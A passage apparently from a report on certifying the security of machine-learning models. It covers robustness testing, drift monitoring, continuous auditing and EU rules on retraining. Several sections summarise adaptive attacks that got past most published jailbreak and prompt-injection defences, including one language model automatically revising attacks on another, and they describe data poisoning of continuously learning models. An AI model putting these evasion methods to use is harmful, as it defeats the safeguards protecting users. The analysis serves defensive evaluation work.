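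If a photograph's total is 3,880εw, random noise can change the label only by producing a result ten standard deviations from the average. The chance of that is less than 1 in 10^22, so no laboratory would see it. An attacker can change the label using less than 3% of the permitted change. Real networks are more complicated, but they often respond to small changes in a similar way, which is why attacks like projected gradient descent work so well.

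More efficient sampling doesn't solve the problem. Some of the methods in the draft of Part 3 estimate the probability of very rare failures. A program can do this by keeping the noisy copies of an input that came closest to causing a failure, varying them, and repeating. If a tenth of the copies get past each stage, and getting past the sixth means an actual failure, the failure rate is about 0.1^6, or one in a million. This takes far fewer runs than ordinary random testing and may turn up a counterexample, but the result is still a probability under random noise. ISO describes these methods as "not sound", meaning that a good result does not guarantee the property.

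### Attackers who adapt

Developers often test a defence against a fixed collection of known attacks. A real attacker can see how the defence responds and change tactics. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) credits Tramèr and colleagues with establishing that researchers must test defences for image classifiers against an attacker who knows the defence and adapts to it. The same has since proved true of language models. An attacker can even automate the process with a second language model that reads each reply and revises the next attempt.

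Published defences have done badly in recent tests. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarises two studies. Zhan and colleagues tested eight defences against indirect prompt injection, and adaptive attacks got past all eight, with success rates above 50%. Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences, including some against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to do things its developer has forbidden. The attacks' reported success rates were mostly above 90%.

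Despite these figures, some products may be harder to attack than others. *Beyond Pattern Matching* attributes the results to attackers who can use the model's internal calculations or find the threshold at which the defence rejects an input. A customer who gets 20 attempts before the provider closes the account is in a weaker position. But the figures do show that a good score against a fixed collection of attacks is weak evidence of robustness. According to the same paper, a detector that does 10% better on such a collection is typically not measurably harder for an adaptive attacker to evade.

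A requirement for the road sign classifier could take this into account by fixing the attacker's effort instead of the attack:

- **Model or system:** version 4.2 of the classifier, including its input filter.
- **Behaviour:** it continues to recognise stop signs.
- **Conditions:** two experts have a copy of the model, a description of its defences and 15 working days. They may change each colour value by up to 2/255.
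- **Acceptable result:** they succeed with no more than 50 of 1,000 photographs that the evaluator has chosen.

A laboratory can test this and reach a verdict, but the verdict depends on the skill of the two experts. A fixed attack gives the same result in every laboratory, but a developer can prepare for it. Adaptive testing is much closer to what a real attacker would do, but a weak team will pass models that a strong team would fail. A scheme could use both, with a fixed attack to compare products and an adaptive one to decide whether they pass. It would also have to check the laboratories, for example by giving them all the same vulnerable model and seeing which of them break it.

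### The comparison with penetration testing

Defenders of attack testing can reply that conventional penetration testing doesn't prove the absence of flaws either. A team that fails to break into a badge reader in three weeks has not shown that nobody can. Buyers accept the result anyway, and the Common Criteria build on it by rating how much effort an attack takes.

For a trained model, as for a firewall, passing an attack test means that particular testers, with the knowledge and time they had, found no successful attack. An evaluator can report that result honestly, and the points table planned in ISO/IEC 25959 would put it on a common scale for image recognition. It would be unreasonable to reject attack tests for models because they fall short of proof, since nobody demands proof for a firewall.

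But the same result should persuade a buyer less when the product is a trained model. Suppose 80% of badge readers really do resist attackers at a certain level, but only 10% of image classifiers do, and a laboratory finds an attack on 80% of the vulnerable products it tests. If it finds nothing, the chance that the product is resistant is:

- Badge reader: 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 95%
- Image classifier: 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 36%

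The percentages are hypothetical, but published defences suggest that resistant models are rare. A laboratory that fails to break a model should first consider whether its attacks were strong enough.

Before penetration testing a conventional product, the evaluator reads the functional specification, traces the requirements through the design and perhaps inspects the code. The attack is then a final check on a product that the evaluator largely understands. For a large neural network, the evaluator may have little evidence beyond the results of the attack.

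Repairs differ too. If testers find that the badge reader accepts an empty badge number, a programmer can add a check, and the testers can confirm that the reader now rejects empty numbers. If they find 50 altered stop signs that fool the classifier, the developer can add photographs of them to the training data with the right labels. The new model may then recognise all 50, but the testers can often find 50 others that fool it, and it may now misread ordinary signs that the old model got right. The laboratory would have to repeat the whole evaluation to check for such errors.

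## What a certificate covers when performance drifts or the model is retrained

A laboratory's result describes one model, tested at one time. Within months the roads may look different, or the developer may have replaced the model, while the certificate is still valid. Three kinds of change can make the result out of date:

- The world changes while the model stays the same. For example, fraudsters adopt a trick that a bank's fraud model has never seen.
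- The provider retrains or replaces the model. For example, the bank trains a new version every month on recent payments.
- The model learns continuously in use. For example, it adjusts its own parameters every night using the day's payments.

### How an unchanged model can stop meeting a security claim

The claim "The login function locks users out after three failures" describes only the product, so it stays true as long as nobody changes the code. The claim "At most 12% of altered fraudulent payments get through" also depends on what fraudsters do, so it can become false when they change their methods, even if the product stays the same.

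Suppose attackers discover that small payments at petrol stations are rarely blocked. A year later, half of all attacks use this trick and 60% of those succeed, while the other half still succeed 12% of the time. The overall success rate is now 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 12% = 36%, three times the certified limit, even though the model's parameter file still has the same hash.

Conventional products can also become less secure without changing, such as when someone discovers a new attack on an encryption method. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), which amended EUCC in December 2025, says that new threats to an unchanged product could require a reassessment. If the product passes, the certification body confirms the certificate or issues one with a later expiry date. If it fails, the body withdraws the certificate and may issue another with a different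 scope.

Someone has to notice the problem before it can prompt a review. In the version of the EUCC rules on the website Lexaris, a certificate holder may request a review when the certificate has less than nine months left, when something that could affect the product's security has changed, or when the holder wants the vulnerability assessment repeated. A bank that doesn't measure its fraud model's performance has no reason to request one. National authorities and certification bodies also monitor certified products, but they don't see the bank's payments.

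These rules fit drift less well when there is no attacker, because a change such as a new road sign design isn't a threat in the usual sense. It may still contradict the assumptions about the product's use and environment, which the certification report has to list. If the report lists the sign designs of 2025 as an assumption, the certificate stays formally valid in 2027 but provides no evidence about how the product handles the new signs.

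### AIC4's performance and reliability criteria

AIC4 makes the provider responsible for handling drift by monitoring the service against its own performance requirements and correcting any shortfalls. Cognigy lists accuracy, sensitivity (recall) and error rate among the measures AIC4 suggests. The provider uses them to check that the service performs as agreed with its customers and to set a baseline for later improvements.

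The reliability criteria, some of which rely on C5, help when a retrained model performs worse than the old one. The provider can use the logs to find when the errors began and a backup to restore the earlier version.

A Type 2 auditor checks whether all this happened during the period, using records such as the alert, the decision to retrain, the validation results and the approval of the new version. But auditors usually work with samples. Suppose the provider retrained every week and released two of the 52 versions without validating them. An auditor who examines ten releases at random would miss both with a probability of:

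(42 / 52) × (41 / 51) = 65%

Suppose the period ends on 31 December and the provider releases another version on 1 January. The report contains no test of the January model. It also can't show whether staff are still watching the error rate, or whether a new sign design has just pushed it up. The report does give the customer evidence that the provider handled such problems properly last year, which is a reason for some confidence in the provider.

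A customer that requests a report once a year, as BSI recommends, may still be relying in early December on evidence from January of the previous year, which is 23 months old. The customer could reduce this problem by requiring the provider to send monthly performance figures and announce each new version. No independent party would have checked those figures when they arrived, but the next auditor could.

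### Measuring drift

A provider often can't measure the error rate in use, because nobody labels the photographs that customers' cars take. It can still compare the new photographs with the training data. The population stability index is a common way to do this. The provider divides the data into groups, called bins, and calculates:

PSI = sum over all bins of (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share / expected share)

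The expected shares come from the training data and the actual shares from recent use. ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the provider sorts photographs by brightness:

| Bin | Expected share | Actual share | Difference | ln(actual / expected) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | 50% | 40% | −0.1 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| Overcast | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dark | 20% | 30% | 0.1 | 0.405 | 0.041 |

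The index is 0.022 + 0 + 0.041, or about 0.063. The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so no product is negative and a change in one bin can't cancel out a change in another.

According to ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), a common rule treats index values below 0.1 as stable, values from 0.1 to 0.25 as moderate drift and higher values as major drift. The photographs in the example would count as stable. But suppose the classifier misreads 1% of bright photographs, 3% of overcast ones and 8% of dark ones. Its overall error rate has risen from 3.0% to 3.7%, so a provider with a 3% target now misses it while the index is still in the stable range.

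The result also depends on the bins. If the provider puts overcast and dark photographs in one bin, the same data gives an index of only 0.041. A requirement should therefore specify the bins before anyone calculates the index.

The index can't detect a change in the right answers if the inputs look the same. If an honest online shop starts cheating its customers, payments to it may have the same amounts and times as before. The index for those features would then stay near zero, although the model should now treat the payments differently.

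A low value doesn't rule out a targeted attack either. Suppose the cars take a million photographs a day and someone puts a sticker on one stop sign, which appears in 200 of them. Even if the sticker moved all 200 from the bright bin to the dark one, the index would rise only from zero to about 0.0000003. A real sticker might not change the brightness enough to move any of them. For small shifts, the index grows roughly with the square of the shift, so a shift one-tenth as large raises it about one-hundredth as much. An attack on a few inputs therefore barely changes the index, even if one of those inputs could cause a fatal accident.

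Monitoring the outputs as well can catch some problems that the inputs don't show. A checklist from AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework for AI, recommends recording the distributions of both inputs and outputs so that the provider can spot divergence when it retrains (Future of Privacy Forum, *Annex Crosswalk Combined with Description from AI Verify Process Checklist 1.24*, 2024). If a retrained classifier detects 30% fewer stop signs on the same roads, someone should find out why before releasing it.

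### Models that learn in use

A continuously learning model may change overnight and no longer match the one the laboratory tested. Its users supply its training data, and some of them may be attackers. Cognigy warns that people could deliberately give a chatbot misleading feedback until it answers wrongly.

The bank's fraud model could have the same weakness. Suppose the bank retrains it every night and counts undisputed payments as legitimate. A fraudster sets up an online shop and makes hundreds of small purchases there with his own cards. The model learns to treat the shop as safe, and he then charges stolen cards there. He doesn't need access to the bank's computers, and every record he adds to the training data is accurate.

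Bezombes and colleagues consider poisoning easy during continuous learning because data quality is very hard to check in real time. They argue that continuous learning in high-risk AI components would require continuous training data checks, monitoring, risk assessment, validation and, if needed, certification. In 2023, they thought all of this was feasible in principle but described its execution as "still the object of R&D".

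They also point out that nobody has settled how often a provider must retrain a model before the process counts as continuous learning. If a scheme had stricter rules for continuous learning, a provider that updates its model every night could try to avoid them by calling each update a new version.

### Continuous auditing since 2023

ETSI's January 2026 specification for continuous auditing replaces occasional audits with automatic measurements. The provider translates legal and technical requirements into metrics with thresholds. Software then collects evidence, such as logs and test results, compares it with the thresholds and updates the system's conformity status. Assessments take place at planned intervals, whenever the provider deploys a new model, and after events such as significant drift.

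ETSI illustrates this with a fictional company that forecasts sales for an online shop. The company checks the population stability index every day and at each deployment, with a limit of 0.20. In the first week of August the index reaches 0.27 and stays over the limit for three days in a row. The status changes to "non-conformant (temporary)", and the company has until 15 August to retrain the model on recent data and adjust how it scales the inputs.

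This would be much faster than waiting for the next annual report. But retraining on recent data is only safe if that data is sound. An attacker could send unusual inputs to trigger the alarm, hoping that the company will train on them. Retraining also gives the index a new baseline. The index falls back towards zero because the training data now resembles recent inputs, whether or not the new model forecasts well.

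A provider can run the method alone, share the results with an outside assessor, or use them to obtain a certificate. ETSI describes a "living certificate", in which a certification body's computers receive evidence continuously and can renew or revoke the certificate automatically. This resembles the "living system" of evaluation that ENISA's Advisory Group called for. The provider is liable for the integrity of the evidence, and the certification body is liable for applying the agreed rules correctly.

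As under AIC4, the provider largely sets its own targets, although other interested parties have to approve them. In another of ETSI's examples, engineers decide that personal data may appear in up to 0.5% of a customer support assistant's outputs and log entries. It appears in 0.3%, so the assistant passes. Software also can't easily replace two experts who spend three weeks looking for a new attack, so evaluations could focus mostly on the parts that are easiest to automate.

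ETSI says the AI Act does not require this method, but expects future harmonised standards to require some form of continuous assessment. Practical experience is limited. Knoblauch and Shrestha (2025) tried the method on a system that answers questions about medical images, but only partly applied the guidelines they had chosen.

EMERALD, an EU research project, has developed tools for continuously certifying cloud services. By April 2025, its software supported the EUCS, C5 and AIC4 criteria, and the team had released a prototype for collecting evidence about AI, according to CORDIS's *Evidence Management for Continuous Certification as a Service in the Cloud*. The project's listed results include a proof of concept for AI certification schemes. Banse, Fanta and colleagues (2025), from the project team, wrote in *EMERALD* that the coming demand for continuous certification "has not yet been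 definitively addressed". The project's planned end date is 31 October 2026, according to Cyberwatching.eu's *EMERALD*.

The certification company DNV is testing a framework for continuous certification in five trials. Its list of deliverables describes AI mainly as a tool for managing risks and preparing evidence. Using AI this way could make certification cheaper, but it doesn't solve the problem of evaluating a model that keeps changing.

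### Is a retrained model a minor or a major change?

According to the regulation on EUR-Lex, an EUCC certificate includes the product's version and the certificate's own period of validity, and the certification report lists the version of each evaluated component. If the developer retrains the face matcher, the certificate does not automatically cover the new version.

The Common Criteria leave the details of re-evaluation to the schemes that use them. For EUCC, the European Commission based its definitions of minor and major changes on documents from groups of authorities that recognise each other's Common Criteria certificates. A minor change "does not adversely impact the assurance expressed in the EUCC certificate", and the certification body handles it through maintenance, without re-evaluating the product's security functions. A major change "may" have an adverse impact on that assurance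 and should lead to a re-evaluation.

The difference between "does not" and "may" means that a doubtful change counts as major. A programmer who changes the colour of a login button can show that the code for counting failed attempts is unchanged. Retraining can change every parameter in a model, and nobody can point to the ones that matter for security.

A retrained model may be less safe than the old version even if its error rate is the same. Suppose the old and new versions of the road sign classifier each misread 300 of the same 10,000 photographs, but have only 200 of those errors in common. The error rate is still 3%, but the new version misreads 100 photographs that the old one got right. If most of those show stop signs at night, the new version is more dangerous.

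Several of the Commission's examples also suggest that retraining is often a major change. Repairing an exploitable vulnerability counts as major, so retraining the face matcher to resist the patterned glasses would require a re-evaluation. A bug fix can be major because its effects are unpredictable, and the effects of retraining are even less predictable. A series of minor changes can also add up to a major one, so a provider could not avoid a re-evaluation indefinitely by retraining a little every week.

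There are exceptions, such as retraining only a part of the product that has no effect on the certified claims. But for a model that performs a security function, the developer usually cannot rule out harm in advance. A full re-evaluation after each update would then be impractical for developers who retrain weekly.

EUCC offers a possible solution. A certificate can include a patch management procedure, which the evaluators assess along with the product and the holder then follows to apply patches. Wallace Ruiz (2026), in *AI Cybersecurity in the Automotive Ecosystem*, suggests extending patch management to model updates and retraining. Ruiz works for the testing company DEKRA and is rapporteur of ENISA's AI Thematic Group. His suggestion implies that the present procedures don't cover retraining adequately.

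### Changes planned in advance under the AI Act

The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when someone substantially modifies a high-risk system. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the system's intended purpose.

Article 43(4) covers systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. A change to such a system and its performance is not a substantial modification if the provider predetermined it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

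The clinic that sells the osteoporosis detector could use this rule. Under its plan, the clinic might retrain the detector every three months on X-rays from the same types of machine, and release a new version only if it misses at most 5% of cases among men and at most 5% among women. A version that meets these conditions would not need another assessment. Training the detector to find fractures too would change its intended purpose, so the plan would not cover that change.

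This is more flexible than treating every uncertain change as major, and it encourages the provider to think about updates before selling the product. But Article 43(4) sets no limit on how wide the planned range may be. A plan that allows the detector to miss up to 40% of cases would be useless, even though it is precise. The assessor has to reject such a plan at the start, because the provider will not have to submit later versions within the range for approval.

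The AI Act's rule doesn't change EUCC, so a retrained detector could avoid a new assessment under the Act and still need a re-evaluation to keep its EUCC cybersecurity certificate.

### Version, procedure or range

A certification scheme could respond to retraining by certifying one model version, the procedure for updating it, or a permitted range of behaviour.

| What the certificate covers | What happens after retraining | Main weakness |
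|---|---|---|
| One model version | The new version needs its own evaluation | Providers may delay useful updates |
| The update procedure | The certificate stays valid if the provider follows the procedure | A good procedure can still produce a bad model |
| A permitted range of behaviour | The certificate stays valid if the new version passes the specified tests | The tests may miss other kinds of failure |

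Certifying a version gives the buyer the clearest information, since a hash shows whether the installed model is the one the laboratory tested. This works well for the face matcher on an office door, which the developer may update only once a year. It could do harm with the fraud model, because a bank that would lose its certificate by retraining has a reason to keep a model that now lets 36% of attacks through.

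Certifying the procedure avoids this. A Type 2 AIC4 report already provides similar evidence. Wallace Ruiz wants evaluators to assess the secure update and retraining mechanisms as well. He thinks full Common Criteria certification could be difficult for dynamic AI systems and proposes SESIP, a lighter evaluation method for connected devices that builds on the Common Criteria. A secure mechanism can stop an attacker from installing their own model, but the developer can still install a worse model trained in good faith.

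*Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications* (2023) proposes verifying the training data, the training process and the model together. This is more convincing than checking the process alone, but a certification scheme would still have to specify how much of the verification to repeat after each update.

A certificate could cover a permitted range of behaviour. Wallace Ruiz has drafted a functional requirement with blanks for the type of attack, the largest permitted change to an input and the highest acceptable error. A retrained model that still met this requirement could keep its certificate. The tests become harder at higher SESIP levels. Level 2 uses random changes or public tools, level 3 uses state-of-the-art attacks suited to the application, and levels 4 and 5 call for formal or semi-formal arguments.

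Repeated testing, however, makes it more likely that a version will pass by luck. In the face matcher example, a component with a false match rate at the limit had a 5% chance of completing 30,000 comparisons without a false match. If a developer trains 20 such versions and tests each on new photographs, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The scheme would need to count failed attempts and require stronger evidence after each one. The developer also shouldn't have access to the test photographs, or it could train the model to do well on those in particular.

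Combining the three seems most defensible for models that change often. The certificate would state the permitted range, the provider would record the hash of each version and test it before release, and an auditor would check regularly that no version had skipped the tests. Experts would still have to attack the model from time to time, and after any large change in its data or design.

This arrangement can't cover a model whose parameters change while customers are using it, because no one can test each new version before it is used. But the provider can separate training from use. The bank could record payments during the day, train a copy of the fraud model on them overnight, and put the copy into service only if it passes the tests. The bank would react to a new type of fraud a day later than it otherwise might, but every payment would go through a model that had passed.
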